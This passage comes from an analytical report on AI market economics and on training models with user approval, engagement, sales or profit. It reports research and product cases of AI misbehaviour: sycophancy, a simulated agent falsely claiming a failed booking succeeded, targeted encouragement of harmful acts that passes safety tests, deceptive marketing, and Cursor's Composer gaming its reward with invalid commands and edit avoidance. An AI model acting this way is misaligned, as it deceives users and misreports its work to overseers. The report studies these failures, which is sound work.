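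The average price customers pay can fall even if sellers don't cut their prices. On Vercel's gateway, it fell by 13.6 per cent in July, mainly because customers moved work to cheaper models. It would have stayed almost flat if they had kept using the same mix of models as in June. About a quarter of the larger teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 per cent. Another quarter paid at least 20 per cent more per token, typically because they had started with cheap models and moved to more expensive ones.

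### Competition from open-weight models

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Any company with enough chips can serve them, and competition among those companies keeps prices low. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same benchmark score. Customers were slow to respond in 2025. Open models never accounted for more than 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens that year, and their share fell after August.

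That changed within months on Vercel's gateway. The table combines Vercel's reports, including the *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), with press accounts of later Vercel reports, including Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* for September.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Anthropic's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | over 60% |
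| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% |
| September | over 71% | about 23% | not given |
| October | not given | not given | about 32% |

In August, open-weight models handled more than half the text traffic, while Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. On average, a token from a closed model cost almost eight times as much as one from an open model. One would expect this if customers sent routine jobs to cheap models and paid for capability where mistakes are expensive.

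By October, Anthropic's share had halved. A drop that large in two months is suspicious, and a change in what Vercel counts could explain part of it. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, which ignores discounts. Even so, the August figures were out of date by the end of the year.

Elsewhere the move to open models looks smaller. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1 per cent of Ramp's business customers that buy AI paid for platforms serving open models in July, up from 4.5 per cent in January. That count omits companies that run open models on their own machines. The telecoms company AT&T does about 40 per cent of its AI work with open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year, according to Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull’AI open-weight*. Tinder's technology chief said frontier models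 were already intelligent enough for 90 per cent of the dating app's tasks. Tinder's annualised AI spending had risen from $1 million to $10 million in six months, and he didn't want another tenfold increase.

More capable open models still earn more. In July, the developers Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90 per cent of the growth in open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway. Their latest models cost more than 11 times as much per token as DeepSeek's, but customers used them for long agent tasks that had previously gone to closed models.

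### Why a smaller reward can mean an earlier release

If customers come to see competing models as interchangeable, they will choose by price. The leading models are close enough to make this commoditisation plausible. In March 2026 the top four developers were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two answers (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). A model with a 25-point lead wins about 54 per cent of votes. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Colander*, calculates that the average frontier model stays on top for 41 days.

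A smaller lead usually earns less, which weakens the economic feedback loop, but it can still make each day of delay more expensive. Suppose a new model will earn an extra $1.2 billion over 120 days, until rivals match it on a date the developer can't change. Each day of delay costs $10 million. If rivals catch up sooner but customers also switch faster, the model might instead earn an extra $800 million over 40 days. The reward for capability has fallen by a third, while the daily cost of delay has doubled to $20 million. A firm that weighs this daily cost against the benefit of another day's testing will test for less time in the second case.

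If price competition reduces the total to $400 million, the daily cost is back to $10 million and the incentive to test is unchanged. So the effect depends on whether customers' faster switching outweighs the lower prices. Customers can switch fast. Two days after Vercel added Astra to its gateway, the model accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models there, despite costing twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the calculation needs daily profits for each model, which nobody outside the companies has.

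How much a frontier developer loses by delaying a release also depends on whether its rivals' release date is fixed. An open-weight developer can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, a technique called distillation, but it needs access to the larger model first. If rivals compete mainly by copying, a later release also delays the copy, and the frontier developer loses much less by waiting. It can't count on this, because Moonshot and other developers also do their own research.

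Commoditisation probably hurts companies without a cheap product most. Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times the average for all other developers on Vercel's gateway in July, and even its cheapest model cost about two-thirds of the gateway average. OpenAI has models that cost a fraction of that. 许 writes in *AI交易裂缝扩大* that OpenAI made its steep price cuts within three days of Moonshot publishing the parameters of Kimi K3. Anthropic relies more on having a model good enough to justify its price, so it has more to lose if it falls behind.

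### Whether customers gain what they pay for

A developer's revenue is what customers pay, while economic value is what they gain from using the product. Either can exist without the other. Someone who gets good advice from the free version of ChatGPT benefits without paying for it, and Stanford HAI reports early estimates that AI's value to consumers grew substantially within a year. A company that pays for an agent to write reports nobody reads adds to the developer's revenue without gaining anything from the reports.

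If AI is worth what a business pays for it, the business should eventually see higher revenue or lower costs. 许 reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no such gains on a large scale yet and says they may or may not come. That fits the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity or employment.

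Customers spend more on programming than on any other use of AI, but that revenue may not match the value they get. An AI company that charges by the token earns more when its model writes more code, but the customer gains only if the code becomes software that somebody wants. People still have to review the code, decide what to ship and find users for it. If the bill grows faster than the benefit, finance departments will eventually question the spending.

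Glyman already wants companies to ask that question. In the interview that Freedom Bunker describes, he says he would gladly give more money to somebody who spends $1,000 on AI to make $10,000, but not to somebody who spends $1,000 on weekly preparation that produces nothing. A flat token budget, which he considers a bit silly, gives both people the same amount.

Adoption figures also don't show whether customers follow capability and profit from it, partly because the figures vary so much. Ramp puts adoption at 56.8 per cent of firms, while Stanford HAI puts it at 88 per cent of organisations. Ramp counts only its own customers, and only those that pay for AI. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* warns that such differences can change researchers' conclusions about AI's economic effects. A firm also counts as an adopter whether it has rebuilt its business around AI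 or bought one subscription.

AI spending varies enormously between firms. The median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median among the top 1 per cent of spenders was about $10,200. That top 1 per cent accounts for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The Atlanta Fed's *How much firms spending on AI and what will happen to headcounts* (2026) found that firms expected to spend an average of $2,068 per employee in 2026, up from $1,358 in 2025. A few heavy spenders could raise that average even if most firms spend very little.

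Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and their spending was below its summer peak. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent. That is a new use, but Ramp's economists expect support teams to choose cheaper models.

Agents that work by themselves could raise spending much further, since they can keep running after staff go home. Ramp looked for signs of such agents in the weekly pattern of use. Sunday's share of business tokens fell from 9.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. This suggests that most AI use still begins with an employee at work and that few firms keep agents running all week. It is weak evidence about how independently agents work, because an agent might run for hours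 after an employee starts it on a Wednesday.

The heaviest spenders include many start-ups that pay with investors' money. In one example traced by 许, the investment firm Coatue helped fund the company behind Cursor, a programming tool that buys large amounts of Claude, and three months later helped lead a funding round for Anthropic. Some of Coatue's first investment could therefore have become Anthropic's revenue, which helps justify the value of the second. Cursor also has paying users, so its purchases reflect some real demand, but start-ups can keep buying at a loss only while investors are willing to fund them.

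If customers spent more on AI than it was worth to them, the loop between capability and revenue would still seem to work at first, because a developer can buy chips with a customer's money whether or not the customer made a profit. But when customers reviewed their budgets, those who pay by use could cut back within days, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* reports that customers negotiating longer contracts have the stronger position. Revenue could then stop rising even if capability kept improving.

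Investors might react before most customers did, because they pay for expected growth. OpenAI has told investors that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Freedom Bunker. Ramp's customers spent 2.1 per cent more on OpenAI tokens in October, a rate that would compound to about 28 per cent over a year. Tripling revenue would require much faster growth, though Ramp's data cover only part of OpenAI's business and one month is weak evidence.

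Spending may be early rather than excessive. In a passage that asator quotes in *KI ist anders*, Demirer and colleagues say that the applications that turn models into useful products are at an early stage in most industries. Firms may have to reorganise their work before they profit, and today's weak results would then be a poor guide to later demand. Developers would still need enough money to last until then. A shortage could delay their next models and would make it harder to hold back a finished one.

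## Experiments that train models on approval, engagement or sales

In the usage-data loop, a developer has a model write several answers and scores each one by something customers do, such as clicking a thumbs-up, buying a product or staying longer. The developer then adjusts the model to produce high-scoring answers more often. Researchers call the score a reward.

Approval, engagement and sales are tempting to use as training rewards because the data is plentiful and costs little to collect, and because companies already want to increase them. But people sometimes reward things that are bad for them, so commercial pressure could make a model worse even at a company that never shortens its testing before release.

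### How a small bias in ratings grows

In an invented example, half of a model's answers are good and a fifth flatter the user, with flattery equally common among good and bad answers. Users give one point for a good answer and 0.2 points for flattery. Differences in quality account for more than 97 per cent of the variation in these ratings, so the ratings look like an excellent measure of quality.

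*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for an idealised version of training on ratings. Training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by e^(β × rating), where β is how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100 per cent.

| β | Good answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 20% |
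| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 40% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 93% |

At first the model's answers get better. Once nearly all of them are good, it can raise its rating only by flattering more. Between β = 5 and β = 20, flattery accounts for about 94 per cent of the increase in the average rating, but a company that watched only that average would see steady progress.

An answer in this example can be both good and flattering. But when the user is mistaken, the model has to either agree or be right, and training makes it agree more often only if agreeing gets higher ratings overall.

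Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models, which are programs trained to predict which answers people prefer, favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several new answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of candidates, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

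So the ratings favoured honesty on most questions, but a model fully trained on ratings agreed with mistaken users more often than the version before that training. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as happens in a deployed product, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether people reward flattery

Reward models only imitate human raters, but *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on real people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where most observers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The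 researchers assigned the flattering and critical versions at random.

People who talked to the flattering chatbot rated its answers about 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. They also felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

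Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the replies caused these differences. It is less clear that people were rewarding flattery, because nobody received a neutral reply and some may have disliked being criticised. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Participants also reported only whether they would return, and a 13 per cent higher survey score doesn't mean 13 per cent more use, let alone more revenue.

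Commercial models were already flattering people. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. Many of those models were old by the end of 2026, and the comparison can't show whether training on ratings caused the flattery.

### Training on simulated users

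In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues had language models play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, because it would be unethical to train a model on vulnerable people until it harmed them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on the latest ratings.

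In one setting, the model tried to book travel with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through.

In another experiment, users described a problem such as a temptation to take drugs. Only 2 per cent of them, whom the researchers had described as gullible or dependent, gave a thumbs-up to encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the other 98 per cent sensible advice. Even when the researchers didn't tell it outright which users were gullible, it could identify them from other cues.

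On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2 per cent gullible users scored about the same as the original. Pre-release testers who don't resemble those users would see a well-behaved model, however long they had to test it.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would rate each answer, so the experiment shows what training does when ratings reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would give such ratings. Similar behaviour appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Training on conversations of up to ten turns didn't noticeably increase the harm, but the training was unstable at that length, so this is only weak evidence that longer conversations don't make the problem worse.

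### Training for sales, votes and likes

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies competition between messages instead of approval. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who read two messages and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

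El and Zou used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages and trains on the one most of the audience prefers. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what audience members thought of both messages. They trained the models on 1,024 items in each setting and tested them on other items. The table compares each model before and after training with text feedback.

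| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation in pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: wins against the untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Unsupported figures in speeches | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: wins against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
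| Unsupported figures in posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten comparisons. However, the paper's best-known result, a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, is weaker than it sounds, partly because the two figures come from different training methods. The sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, after which Llama won 56.3 per cent of its sales contests and misrepresentation rose by about 6 per cent. The 14 per cent rise came with text feedback and amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

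That increase could be noise. El and Zou had GPT-4o check the messages three times, and its estimates for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent. Its lowest estimate for the trained model was also 2.54 per cent.

The result for Qwen's social media posts is much firmer. Unsupported figures nearly tripled, and the three checks agreed closely. But the same training made Llama's posts more accurate and won them more likes, while Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate with almost no gain in sales. Deception and success often rose together, but these exceptions make it doubtful that success required deception.

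The measures are also rough. El and Zou count any figure missing from the source as disinformation, even if it is true. Populist language isn't necessarily false either. They repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misrepresentation and populism again rose on average, but unsupported figures in campaign speeches didn't, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

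The increases occurred even though every prompt told the models to stay faithful to the source. The instruction may still have prevented some deception, but El and Zou report no run without it for comparison. Training may also have weakened the instruction's effect, because whenever an embellished pitch won, the model trained on an example of embellishing after being told to be accurate.

When 38 real people compared sales pitches for 49 products, they chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. That is very close to the simulated result, which suggests that the simulated shoppers were a reasonable guide to which pitches people like. But the participants spent no money and received no products. Real shoppers can return goods and write bad reviews, which would eventually make some lies unprofitable.

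El and Zou did not compare their models with one trained on randomly chosen messages, so the extra training itself may have caused some of the change. A shop could try this without a frontier developer's budget, since one training run took an hour or two on a single chip. OpenAI's service for customising models rejected their election training job but accepted the ones for sales and social media.

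### Rewarding agents with profit

Training on profit leaves out the audience's opinion. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum price, and the difference was the gain they could share by reaching a deal.

The researchers first tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, without training them on profit. An AI judge scored honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even at one's own expense. When only one side knew both limits, that side's score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the score for statements that are technically true but misleading. That side gained nothing by misleading the other. When the seller knew both limits, the buyer still took 58 to 70 per cent of the available gain.

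Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained agents with bargaining profit as the reward. The agents got better deals and became less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, sellers came out ahead and the total gain fell, which in this game means that more negotiations ended without a deal. No real buyers took part, and people also bluff about their limits when they haggle.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a different result in simulated customer service. Its test first checks that an agent knows what a customer is owed, such as a refund, then gives the agent a business reason to refuse. Training with business-oriented rewards didn't increase deception beyond what chance could explain for any of the rewards tested. Training with one reward that graded the deception itself made lies more successful in conversations where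 agents had no business reason to refuse, but it didn't make agents lie more often when they had such a reason.

The kind of lie may explain the difference. Negotiators commonly hide their limit to get a better price, but to lie, the customer-service agents had to contradict a written policy they had already interpreted correctly. If this explanation is right, training on profit is most likely to increase dishonesty where misleading statements are common and hard to check, as in advertising.

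*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that GPT-5 agents in a simulated bidding contest fabricated more when allowed to deceive, but didn't win more often. Rewarding profit can also hurt customers without any false statement. In a simulated pricing game in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), simple learning programs trained on profit punished a rival that departed from the going price, which helps keep prices high.

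Several other recent simulations measure how much profit models make but don't train them to make more. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), for example, models run firms in a coffee supply chain. Such tests can reveal misconduct by existing models, but they can't show whether training models to make a profit would worsen it.

Commercial training differs from all these experiments. Companies do train on live feedback, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025 and Cursor's programming tool, but they can combine it with other rewards, and real users can catch a lie that a simulated user is bound to miss. Companies also have far more ratings and can optimise harder, which turns a small bias into a large one in the invented example. The effect probably has the same direction in commercial training wherever ratings favour bad answers, but its size is almost certainly different.

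### Remedies and where they failed

A developer can subtract points for flattery. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the invented example, that penalty is 0.2 points, which keeps flattery at 20 per cent however hard the developer optimises. They didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

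The penalty works only on flattery that the developer can detect. Suppose a quarter of the flattering answers in the example are too subtle for the detector. At β = 10, total flattery reaches 39 per cent instead of 65, but the subtle kind rises from 5 to 28 per cent of all answers, while the developer's measurements would show flattery falling.

Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harm. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go in such weather.

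They also mixed in examples from standard safety training. Even when these made up to three-quarters of the data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But the mixture improved the model's scores on public safety tests, so a developer that relied on those tests could have released a harmful model with more confidence.

Separate training for honesty has worked better in customer service. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, it significantly reduced deception even when agents had a business reason to lie. The honest answer was easy to identify because a written policy set out what each customer was owed, whereas no such policy exists for advice about a quarrel with a friend.

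Asking users to rate advice a month later might help, because by then they may know whether it was good. Williams and colleagues name users' short-sightedness as one source of bad ratings, and Cheng and colleagues want developers to aim for long-term outcomes, but neither group tested delayed ratings. If the delay cut the bonus for flattery in the invented example from 0.2 points to 0.05, flattery would reach 29 per cent instead of 65 at β = 10, but it would still reach 65 per cent at β = 40. Waiting is also awkward for a company that replaces its models every few months.

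Warning users seems to do little to protect them from flattery. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person. Those told it came from an AI trusted it less, but flattery distorted their judgement just as much. Replacing a warm, human-like style with a neutral one didn't protect participants either.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) relies on a marketplace operator, who can change what dishonest agents earn by penalising their reputation. This changes the incentive rather than the model, which makes sense if profit causes the dishonesty. But it requires an operator with power over the seller, and a developer that trains a chatbot on its own users' approval has no such operator.

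## Records of products that learn from their users

Unlike participants in an experiment, customers can cancel a subscription or come back the next day. Several companies have described what happened when they trained models on customers' behaviour or used that behaviour to choose between models.

### Longer conversations at Chai

On the Chai app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The app had millions of daily users by 2023. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to get users to talk for longer and return more often.

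Chai's chatbot wrote four possible replies to each message. A smaller model picked the reply most likely to hold the user's attention, and the user saw only that one. Chai trained the smaller model on past conversations from the app, so the company didn't have to pay anyone to label them. One version counted a reply as engaging if the user kept talking afterwards, another if the user didn't press the button for a different reply, and a third only if both were true.

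The researchers ran a 30-day A/B test, giving each version its own group of new users. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no such selection.

| Replies chosen so that the user | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most did the least to improve retention. A company can therefore pursue one of these goals without the other. According to the paper's abstract, conversations up to 70 per cent longer translate into a rise of more than 30 per cent in retention, but conversations were only 17 per cent longer in the test that produced that rise.

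Chai also benefited from having many users. Each tenfold increase in the smaller model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making that model ten times bigger added about 5. In this simple form of the usage-data loop, an app with more users gets more training data, which can help it keep them engaged.

Irvine and colleagues measured only engagement. Somebody who opens the app every day for a month may enjoy it or depend on it, and both count as success in the retention figure. The paper also has placeholders in place of some numbers, so its smaller results deserve some caution.

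### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025 to make ChatGPT's personality more helpful. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

Staff watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

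OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Together they let readers separate what went wrong in training, in testing and in the decision to release.

OpenAI trains its models using several rewards at once, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is roughly what one would expect from the laboratory studies of sycophancy.

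The ratings are the most likely cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown this. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the new reward. In its shorter explanation, OpenAI describes ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Both explanations could be right if ratings had previously played a smaller part.

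The testing failed because nobody was measuring sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but here the user was the person at risk. The tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version.

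OpenAI judged those A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just added to training. If users click thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model scores well in both training and the test. A longer test with more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* states that testers had instructions to focus on tone and style. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which doesn't establish that it gave them such instructions.

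OpenAI then released the update despite its testers' doubts because users liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call". This was a failure of judgement separate from the gap in testing, since the testers had warned the company before the release.

Neither explanation mentions a deadline, a rival or a revenue target. Testing time is at issue in the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, but there is little sign that it was here, and OpenAI could presumably have kept the old version for a few more weeks with little harm to its business. The episode is better evidence that commercial incentives can affect how much care a company takes over a release even when they don't shorten the testing. OpenAI needs people to like its product, which gave it good reason to trust a measure of whether they did, and it trusted that measure too much.

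OpenAI changed its release rules after the April update. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to stop a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for volunteers in some cases, and announcements of smaller updates with their known limitations. Under these rules, testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But OpenAI still weighs those doubts against the A/B results itself, and outsiders can't see how often they stop a release.

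The promise in the shorter explanation to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction addresses the cause more directly, at the price of slower feedback.

OpenAI didn't estimate how many people the update harmed. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times later wrote about chatbot users in "They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling", which prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. Cases like these matter for judging chatbots in general, but anyone blaming this update for one of them would have to show that the conversations took place during the few days it was live, or that earlier versions had the same fault.

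### Cursor's coding models

Cursor, the programming tool, trains its own models on what its customers do. One of them, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept it or keep typing.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on things like the length of the suggestion.

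The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost all of the improvement came from interrupting programmers less. If they had previously accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and the number they ignored would fall from 700 to 487.

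Here the usage-data loop worked as intended. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and hired raters would have difficulty judging when a programmer in the middle of a task wants to be left alone. The choice of reward still mattered a lot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how the company first trained its rival tool, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions, so it began to measure how much of the accepted code programmers kept.

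Cursor's method works properly only with data from the version it is currently training, so Cursor has to release each version to customers to find out how to improve the next one. This makes release a step in training, while most developers treat it as the end. For Tab, each cycle took between one and a half and two hours.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming jobs. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of customer use into rewards, adjusts the model, runs automated tests to check that the model hasn't become worse, and releases the new version. It can do this as often as every five hours. In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28 per cent more often, complaints in follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and delays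 fell by 10.3 per cent.

The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margin of error or number of users. They might add up over many cycles, but a single comparison can't show whether they do.

Composer also found two ways to earn better scores without doing better work. One was to write an invalid tool command, such as a malformed request to open a file, when it was likely to fail at the task. Composer learned to do this because Cursor used to discard any example that contained an invalid command. With Tab's simplified numbers, attempting a task with a 10 per cent chance of success earns −0.15 points on average, while an invalid command earns zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

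Composer then learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Good programmers ask questions too, so this was harder to recognise as a fault. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits and changed the reward again. A score of zero for doing nothing is sensible for Tab, since nobody asked for a suggestion, but Composer's users had asked for an edit.

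Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. That seems right for faults that people notice, but an edit with a security hole that nobody notices stays in the customer's code and counts as a success. Artificial tasks don't prevent cheating either. Cursor reported unexpected cheating when it trained a later model, Composer 2.5, on tasks it had generated itself.

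This cycle leaves time for automated tests but hardly any for testers to form an impression. OpenAI needed a weekend to be sure about its April update, and Cursor could release nine more versions in that time. Releasing this quickly is defensible for a coding tool, because the programmer can reject a bad edit and Cursor can quickly replace a bad version. It would be much harder to defend for a chatbot that people ask whether to leave their husband or stop taking their medicine.

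### What advertising does to an extra minute

Until February 2026, extra time that people spent on the free version of ChatGPT brought in no direct revenue. That month, OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free version and on ChatGPT Go, an $8-a-month subscription.

*OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses* (Stan, 2026) reports that the price of a thousand ad views fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue* (Asianet Newsable) cites Similarweb data showing that about 26 per cent of ChatGPT's answers carried an ad by the end of August. At that share and $25 per thousand views, an extra answer would bring in about 0.65 cents on average.

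Whether that makes an extra answer profitable depends on the model. An answer with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1 cent at OpenAI's list price for GPT-5.6 Terra and about a tenth of that for Luna. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

Ad revenue varies widely around the average from one conversation to another. Ads appear when a question suggests that the user wants to buy something, so ten more minutes about a family quarrel may earn nothing, while two minutes about hotels may earn several cents. OpenAI also lets advertisers pay by the click, in which case a view alone earns nothing. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI more reason to encourage conversations about shopping than long conversations. Long conversations may still help, because if the user has left personalisation on, OpenAI can use some information from their wider activity to choose ads.

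For now the incentive is small. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced at the end of August that advertising had reached a run rate of $1 billion, about 2.5 per cent of the company's total. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users, so ads brought in about a dollar per user per year, although many users lived in countries without ads. A one-year Go subscription brings in as much as ads did from nearly a hundred users.

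The incentive is growing fast, but how fast is uncertain. In December, EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported that the rate had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season. According to 聯合新聞網's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？*, Friar conceded that the $3 billion figure was based on annualizing revenue from a single day, Cyber Monday, one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so OpenAI earned about $8 million from ads that day.

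OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out the company's safeguards before the test began. Ads are labelled and kept separate from answers, and they don't influence them. Advertisers don't see conversations. OpenAI doesn't show ads near subjects such as health and politics, or to users it believes are under 18. The company also says it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. People on the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day, so OpenAI treats viewing ads as something users give in exchange for more use.

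Reece (2026), a software developer, replied that once a company earns money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust answers from a model trained to bring in advertising revenue. OpenAI denies that ads affect its answers, and none of these critics shows that they do.

A company could drift in that direction without training a model on revenue. In 2025 OpenAI compared new versions partly by usage patterns. If it still does, a version that mentions products more often, or gives people more reasons to come back, could win the comparison without anyone intending it. The pledge about time spent wouldn't prevent this either. The change at Chai that raised retention by a quarter barely lengthened conversations.

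OpenAI (2026) reported in March that the ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them. That is mildly reassuring, but these measures have the same weakness as the A/B tests of April 2025, because users can't object to an influence they haven't noticed. Outside researchers could test for it better by comparing the answers that people with and without ads get to the same questions.

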